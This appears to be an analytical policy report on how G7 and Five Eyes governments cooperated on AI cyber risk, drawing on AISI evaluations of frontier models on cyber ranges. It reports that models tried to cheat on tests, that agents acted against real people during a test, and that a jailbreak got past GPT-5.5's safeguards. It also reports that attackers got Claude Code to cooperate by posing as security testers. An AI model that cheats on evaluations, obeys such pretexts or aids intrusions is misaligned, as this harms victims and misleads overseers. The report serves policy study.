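G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May, two days after the cyber agencies met. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists all seven members, the EU and invited countries including Brazil, India and Kenya as participants. The G7 ministers adopted a joint declaration and made secure AI the first of its four priorities.

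In the G7 declaration, ministers recognise that AI systems can have design flaws and cyber security vulnerabilities, and that malicious people may misuse AI for cyber attacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They do not rank these risks. They want to address them in a "pro-innovation" way and argue that people will adopt AI more readily if they can trust it.

Their main new step on risk was to start discussions about comparing methods of risk assessment. These were to include members of the International Network and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does research and sets policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. Comparison is necessary because two developers can use the same word for different findings. One might call a model's cyber risk "high" if the model helps an expert work faster, and another only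 if it lets a beginner carry out an attack. A government that reads both reports could easily conclude that the first model is more dangerous when it was only rated on a stricter scale.

The ministers left these comparisons for later and did not adopt a common cyber test or a score above which a model would need extra safeguards. AI-enabled attacks were one of many subjects on the agenda. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release on the meeting, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, leads with new principles for children's safety online and mentions cyber attacks only briefly.

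The declaration's support for AI openness complicates the work on security. The ministers praise openness for spreading the technology and supporting research, and they published a shared vocabulary for different degrees of it. Openness can help defenders, since a small security company can study a model it could not afford to build. But once a developer has released an open-weight model, it cannot take back the copies that attackers have downloaded. The ministers mention the need to manage possible risks but do not settle when a model's cyber abilities would make an open release unwise.

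### The October statement

The ministers met again, online, on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. This time the French presidency issued a chair's statement on AI security. Such a statement records the presidency's account of a discussion and generally carries less weight than a declaration that all the ministers adopt. In it, the presidency also gave its own view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are global, because their development, use and effects cross borders.

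According to 春夏冬, the statement divides the risks into those that come from the models themselves and those that come from people who misuse them. Cyber risk appears in both parts:

- Models can have cyber security problems, or behave in unintended ways that could lead to loss of control.
- Malicious users can employ models in cyber attacks, or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

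The October discussion importantly added the possibility of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily stop them. In May the ministers had named design flaws, vulnerabilities and misuse, but not loss of control. This extended the discussion beyond criminals and hostile states to the behaviour of the models themselves. A cyber agency used to looking for a human attacker may need different evidence when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to.

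The ministers then discussed suitable steps developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before it goes on the market and while customers are using it. The Five Eyes agencies had not asked developers for any such measures in June. The G7 ministers discussed them but did not impose any.

The statement's clearest conclusion is that G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reports that the ministers also discussed rapid reporting and response when attackers use advanced AI. It says misuse of AI was one suspected factor behind a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computer systems.

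Governments will have to agree on what to report before they can share reports well. If one country reports every attack in which a criminal used AI to write an email, and another reports only attacks that an AI agent carried out, they will learn very little by comparing their totals. Governments also have to decide who may see a report. A company may tell its own government about a flaw but object if officials in seven other governments or institutions learn of it before the patch is ready.

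Jiji Press says the ministers agreed at the meeting to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. That is a fair summary of the direction, but the ministers still had to choose the methods and decide whether to use them.

### Existing work and a possible new group

The ministers preferred to build on existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Besides national bodies, the statement lists four sources of help:

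- the International Network, for measuring advanced AI
- international and European standards organisations, particularly ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023

Under the Hiroshima framework, developers voluntarily report how they follow an international code of conduct, and their answers are public. The first round in April 2025 covered 19 organisations, and 31 had answered the revised version by 2 October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so the number from elsewhere doubled from 12 to 24. The framework can help governments compare how developers manage risk, but it is much less suited to an attack in progress, when officials need to know within hours which systems an intruder has reached.

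春夏冬 argues that using existing work suits Japan, because Tokyo can bring a framework it already runs instead of competing for influence over a new institution. It also saves the other members the time needed to design one. However, none of the listed bodies was set up specifically to coordinate four separate G7 groups in an emergency.

To deal with that problem, the ministers considered creating a dedicated high-level group to help the G7 tracks coordinate, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier models affects several of them at once. In the hypothetical attack on the payment company, the group could bring together senior finance, cyber, digital and foreign policy officials, who would otherwise have to work through four separate chains of contact.

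The statement presents the group as one of several possible ways to strengthen coordination, and the ministers did not create it at the October meeting. The group would be useful in an emergency only if its members had enough authority to speak for several ministries at home. 春夏冬 makes this point about Japan, where the government would have to decide in advance which ministries send people and who coordinates them. Otherwise, officials could reach the right international meeting quickly and then have to wait for instructions from their capital.

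G7 foreign ministers also discussed AI when they met in Paris on 9 and 10 November (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*, 2026). They warned that malicious actors can use AI for cyber attacks and crime, and stressed the importance of security in AI governance, according to the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*. AI was one of many subjects in the declaration, which also covered Ukraine, the Middle East and critical minerals.

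G7 members agree on the danger but have not always accepted the same text. Japan took part in a separate international meeting on AI security that France hosted in November, but declined to sign the meeting's final document. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara thought it too early to commit to a particular approach. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi nevertheless promised more cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, the two subjects the G7 ministers had discussed in October. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have considerable influence over how much time the four groups spend on these subjects.

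## Did cyber risk really come first?

Cyber security appears to be the first AI subject on which agencies from every Five Eyes and G7 country published detailed joint guidance, in November 2023. It was not the first AI risk their governments named, as the earliest declarations covered several dangers at once. The 2023 guidance was about protecting AI systems, not attackers who use AI. Joint advice on AI-enabled attacks came mostly in 2026.

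### The early declarations covered many risks

On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process's principles and code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems for a list of risks, particularly before release. The text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks first, followed by offensive cyber capabilities, such as helping someone discover vulnerabilities. Information Age drew attention to another item, models that copy themselves or train other models, which is a loss-of-control risk. The order may not be a ranking, but it does not put cyber first.

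Later the same week, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. They were "especially concerned" about both cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation, unintended problems of control, and risks in daily life, such as in employment. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. China and the United States could both accept the declaration partly because it required little of them.

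At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement gives two examples of AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. The statement does not mention cyber attacks as a danger from AI.

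They also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would create a severe risk without added safeguards. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025. If they had succeeded, biological weapons or loss of control might now be the standard example of early cooperation. But two years after Seoul, G7 ministers were only starting to discuss how to compare their methods of assessing risk.

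The governments at Seoul had more success building institutions. In a separate declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), they supported the creation of AI safety institutes and cooperation between them. These institutes were to study many risks, so this step did not favour cyber either.

### The guidelines of November 2023

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led the development of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, working with CISA, and published them on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. CISA's announcement is dated a day earlier (CISA, 2023). According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines.

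NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatory agencies from every Five Eyes and G7 country, as well as from Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. China had supported the Bletchley Declaration but is not on the list. New Zealand's cyber centre signed the guidelines almost eleven months before New Zealand joined the declaration, so the agencies did not have to wait for a broader political agreement.

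The guidelines cover four stages in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. A company building a chatbot for a hospital, for example, should ask at the design stage who might try to extract patients' records through it, and should keep watching for such attempts once the hospital is using it. The advice is for organisations that provide AI systems, whether they build everything themselves or add to another company's model. In this respect the agencies asked more of the AI industry in 2023 than the Five Eyes agencies did in June 2026, when they addressed business leaders in general.

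The 2023 guidelines would do little to stop even a chatbot that is perfectly secure against intruders from helping a customer write an exploit for someone else's software. Joint advice from cyber agencies on attackers who use AI came with the G7 declaration of May 2026 and the Five Eyes call to action the following month. Dating cooperation on AI-enabled attacks from November 2023 therefore means counting work on a related but different problem.

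Joint testing covered other areas besides cyber from the start. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described these as the first results the two institutes had shared. In autumn 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also ran a pilot exercise with general benchmarks, including one for languages, and no cyber tasks.

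### From "safety" to "security"

The political language changed in February 2025. At the summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not "AI safety", Fortune (2025) reported. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI because it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. On 14 February, days after the summit, British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

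Computing was only partly right to take this as a move towards cyber security and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons first, then cyber attacks, then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse, with the Home Office. The government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

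Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original 2023 mandate. Both accounts are partly true. The government gave up the idea of one institute studying every kind of harm from AI, but research on the most dangerous capabilities continued. The institute's researchers still study loss of control, although the announcement does not list it among the institute's priorities.

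The American change went further. When the US institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Cyber does come first in this list, and loss of control is missing. Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

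Both governments had narrowed their agenda, and cyber risk became more prominent because fewer topics remained. Biological and chemical weapons stayed on the list in both countries, so the turn to "security" cannot by itself explain a concentration on cyber. The word also does not reliably show what a policy covers. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 uses the heading "Promoting Secure AI", but the British government's web page for it, G7 (2026), lists the topic as "AI safety".

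### Three years of ministerial communiqués

If governments had moved steadily towards cyber, the yearly meetings of Five Eyes security ministers should show it. They don't.

The Five Country Ministerial (2024) put AI at the top of its communiqué. The ministers expected AI to create new security weaknesses and to let hostile groups work faster and on a larger scale. They listed malware as a particular concern, alongside disinformation, terrorist content, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. The communiqué's section on cyber security covered ransomware, online fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure but did not mention AI. At that point the ministers were treating AI and cyber attacks largely as separate subjects.

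The Five Country Ministerial (2025) met in London in September and published a communiqué with no section on AI or cyber security. The ministers mentioned AI as a way to manage borders, a source of child abuse material, and a technology that both terrorists and the authorities could use. They condemned state-sponsored hackers who target people in government, but did not connect those attacks to AI. The communiqué from Sydney, less than a year later, again had a section on AI, this time with a commitment on access to frontier models for cyber security.

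The London text is weak evidence that the governments had lost interest, because ministers choose only a few subjects for each communiqué and their agencies carry on with other work that may be secret. But it shows that in September 2025 AI-enabled cyber attacks were not yet a subject that all five wanted to raise publicly. The G7's digital ministers changed course over a similar period. The first topic in their declaration in Montréal in December was AI for growth (G7, 2025), but less than six months later the first topic was secure AI.

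### The agreement on children's safety

The ministers who met in Paris on 29 May 2026 were much more specific about children than about cyber attacks. The G7 (2026) adopted seven principles on children's safety, and called on digital services to put them into practice:

1. Check users' ages in ways that are reliable and protect privacy.
2. Build in safety from the start, with protective default settings.
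3. Prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.
4. Give parents effective controls.
5. Teach children to use digital technology critically.
6. Assess and reduce risks to children.
7. Cooperate with researchers, families and other outsiders.

The principles are set out in some detail. Under them, for instance, recommendation systems should not maximise the time and attention children give to a service. AI is only part of the subject, but the ministers were concerned about chatbots that can manipulate children and about AI-generated abuse images. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers could use the principles to find things to change, but that day's declaration contains no comparable list on cyber attacks for companies that develop frontier models.

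The G7's 2026 text on protecting children online continues work that began before today's chatbots existed, although Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called it the first joint G7 approach to the subject. The G7 (2021) had already included child protection in its internet safety principles, which asked companies to give priority to children's safety on services that children might use and to protect them from illegal and harmful material. The 2026 text is longer and more precise, and adds AI.

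G7 leaders welcomed the new principles in June and asked ministers to meet regularly and assess progress. Countries may still apply them in their own ways, and companies have no new legal duty to comply. UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* called on the G7 and industry to publish and carry out an implementation plan with clear deadlines. The agreement therefore has much the same weakness as the joint texts on cyber, but it clearly shows that allies could agree practical measures on another AI-related danger.

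### The record for each risk

The table lists the earliest publicly documented joint step of each kind. Governments may still have acted where an entry is marked "Not found", since a less prominent text may exist and some cooperation is secret.

| Risk | Joint declaration | Joint guidance devoted to the risk | Joint test | Joint operational measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | On securing AI systems, November 2023; on AI-enabled attacks, May 2026 | US and UK institutes, November 2024 | Not found for AI; ministers promised joint disruption of cyber attackers in 2024 |
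| Chemical and biological misuse | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Not found | US and UK institutes, November 2024 (biology) | Not found |
| Loss of control | Hiroshima code, October 2023 (self-replication) | Not found | Not found; the November 2024 test covered AI development, a related skill | Not found |
| Children's safety online | G7 principles, 2021 (not about AI); Five Eyes ministers, 2024 (AI-generated abuse material) | G7 principles, May 2026 | Not found | Not found for AI; ministers noted joint work against offenders in 2025 |
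| Jobs | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 (risks in employment, in general terms) | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Governments' discussions about jobs have mostly been about how to prepare people for AI. The ministers at Seoul wanted to explore retraining, and in May 2026 the G7 announced a tool to help small companies judge whether they are ready to use AI. The tool may help some workers adapt, but it is not a joint plan for people who lose their jobs.

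Cyber came first in guidance, and even that depends on what counts as guidance. The Hiroshima code also guides developers, and it covers weapons and self-replication as well as cyber. But it has only a short entry on each danger, while the cyber agencies wrote a separate document covering an AI system from design to daily use. No similar document on biological misuse or loss of control is known from those years.

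Cyber came first as a subject of detailed advice from specialist agencies. By 2026, security ministers, financial authorities and cyber agencies were also giving it attention within the same few months, which is a better reason to single it out than any date in 2023. Governments did not jointly recognise or test cyber risk any earlier than biological misuse, and no joint operation against an AI-enabled attack is publicly documented.

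## What can frontier models do in cyber attacks, and how do governments know?

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help. AISI had secured the network to a good standard and had not deliberately left a way in. Most of the public government evidence on such abilities comes from AISI, which uses three kinds of test: single tasks, estimates of the longest task a model can complete reliably, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can safely run a whole attack. No security team defended the network in any of the range tests described below, and there is much less evidence about real attacks.

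### Single tasks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. A tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. A model that returns the flag must have found and used the weakness, so scoring is easy. AISI sorts its challenges by difficulty, with expert as the highest level.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The scores are averages over five runs, and a model could use up to 50 million tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes, in each run. A larger token budget lets a model work longer and try more ideas.

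A model can do well on single tasks and still fail at whole attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that completes each step 95% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). If it completed each step 98% of the time, it would succeed in about 52%. This calculation is too pessimistic because real models can often retry a failed step, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can more than double the number of complete attacks.

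### The length of task a model can complete

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method:

1. AISI gives each task in a set of narrow cyber tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
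2. It runs the models on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, it calculates the length of task that each model would complete 80% of the time.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the set.

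In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a modest change in the doubling time makes a large difference to annual growth. The last row of the table uses the rounder figure from a letter that British ministers sent to businesses on 15 April, as reported in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

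| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| About 4 months (ministers' letter, April 2026) | 8 times | 2 hours 8 minutes |

AISI measured the length of tasks that models can complete, though Eastern Eye describes "cyber capabilities" as doubling. A model that can complete tasks twice as long will not necessarily break into twice as many companies or do twice as much damage.

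The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. Because METR uses different tasks, the similar trend makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the result.

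The estimates are much weaker for the newest models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trends, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The longest task in its test set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time within the token limit, and the sixth when AISI removed the limit. When a model passes almost every task, testers can't tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before it began to fail.

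The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable from one year to the next, but those results understate what the models can do. An attacker with money to spend would have no reason to stop at the limit. Without it, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate a time horizon.

### Whole attacks on a weakly defended network

AISI uses cyber ranges to learn whether a model can combine many skills in a single attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens on both ranges, 40 times its limit for the time horizon tasks.

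| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | 95% interval for the success rate | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | 11–60% | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 31–83% | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | 11–60% | No |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the first version, but ten attempts are too few to establish that it was really better on this range. The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the limits are

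(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%. A true success rate of 45% would fit both versions' results.

Even if the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, they would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" is further evidence of improvement, although it also rests on only ten attempts. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for their results on writing exploits, which makes it easier to judge whether one model is really ahead of another.

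Ten attempts are enough to show that an attack is possible. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026, and three successes showed that one could. An attacker who can try repeatedly may also need only one success. If the true success rate is 30%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Its failure on "Cooling Tower" reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections that came first. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that GPT-5.5 had the same difficulty.

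### The hardened range

AISI concluded from the April results that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and automated protection on its machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area without login details or instructions on how to proceed.

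AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
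| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what the model usually needed.

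This sample is also small, but the result is much clearer. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval of 76–100% for the success rate, and the older model never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

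AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human expert could all help a model do more. However, this describes the models' ability, not the chance that they would succeed against a real company. Several features of the test made the attack easier:

- An error in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.
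- No person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services. Old equipment would often help an attacker, while a cloud provider's security tools might stop one, so these differences could make the test harder or easier than a real attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he warned against treating the test as proof that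 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

Irregular, a private laboratory, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, so a model that defeats one hardened network may fail against another.

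Testers also have to rule out cheating, because a model that finds the answer to a challenge on the internet may score well without having the skill being tested. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. AISI had already tightened internet access after an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents acted against real people during a test, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

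### Why test success is not a forecast of damage

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. A criminal using the public version must first get past those safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so the model doesn't refuse them. This can be easy. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

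Developers have since strengthened this barrier. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, and a patient attacker can make many requests, although repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice and close the account.

Attackers also have to get into a real network and avoid or outpace the people defending it. "The Last Ones" leaves out the break-in, and neither it nor Zero Energy includes defenders. AISI noted in its April evaluation that the models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. An attack that succeeds on a range but would set off alerts in a real network might be stopped within minutes at a bank with staff on duty all night, but could work at a small manufacturer that nobody monitors after hours.

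The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Suppose a criminal group attacks 50 companies a year by hand and breaks into 20% of them, or 10. If AI agents let the group attack 5,000 companies a year, it would break into 50 even at a 1% success rate. A cyber range measures how often a model succeeds against one network, but not how many networks criminals will attack or how much harm they will do once inside.

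Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no visible disaster followed its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, discussed this argument in its review of the evidence on Mythos. The lack of a disaster is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to build new tools into their work and victims may not discover an intrusion for months.

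### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known account of an attack run largely by AI came from a developer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers had got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

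Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. The company did not publish the technical traces that would have let other defenders search for the same intruders, and outsiders could not check its estimate of the AI's share of the work. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if customers believe that attackers already have AI tools. The company itself reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which would have forced the attackers to check its work.

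Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, which victims and police normally cannot see. Its report is therefore good evidence that someone tried to automate much of an espionage campaign, but weaker evidence that automation made the campaign more successful, since most of the targets apparently kept the attackers out.

Governments have since reported more cases, in less detail. By December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Without a public account of what the AI did in each case, outsiders cannot tell whether a model ran the intrusion or only helped someone write a convincing email.

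The NCSC's annual figures do not settle the matter either. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, as ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports. It gave support in 337 of them and judged 80 to be nationally significant. These totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways:

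- a flaw in an application open to the public
- a deceptive message
- misuse of a genuine account
- a weakness in a remote access service

Because AI can help with each of these, an attack that used it may look much like one that did not.

The NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents and blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He also named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

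The NCSC's forecasts have also become more specific. In 2025, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security did not improve. In November 2026, it called a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. On the scale used by British intelligence analysts, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40–50% and "highly likely" means about 80–90%. The two forecasts concern different events, so the numbers do not measure how much the danger grew, but it should be possible to check the second forecast by 2029.

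### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate their response, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC. The public evidence is strongest for strengthening systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that frontier AI has helped officials in two British pilot schemes find and fix over 1,000 flaws in government computer systems.

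That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, or how many of them staff would have found anyway. Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, as Rapid7's count showed, so most repairs probably do not prevent an attack. But a single repair can still be very valuable. During its two-week search of its own research platform, AISI found a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and fixed it on a test copy.

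Using frontier models in their own cyber defence also gives governments evidence that cyber ranges cannot. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) argues that the British government learns only a limited amount from tests in artificial environments, and describes its trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. A real government network has old software, unusual settings and services that must keep running. An AI tool that finds every flaw in a simulation may produce false alarms on a real network, or suggest a fix that breaks something else.

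An earlier contest, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), measured finding and fixing software flaws separately. Teams built AI systems to do both, and DARPA planted 70 flaws in software for the final. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43, at a cost of $152 per fix. In the previous year's semi-final, the teams' systems had found 37%.

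DARPA announced these results in August 2025, and frontier models have improved much since. According to Socket, GPT-6 Astra discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests of an operating system. A criminal who made the same discoveries could have exploited them as zero-days. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and is withholding the product names while some systems may remain unpatched.

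Installing patches on every machine is still the slowest part of fixing vulnerabilities. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours. The Verizon figures that CISA cited in June suggest that organisations typically take weeks, even for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Even when an AI model writes a patch in minutes, organisations still need to test it before installing it.

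## Why did allied governments act together on cyber before other AI risks?

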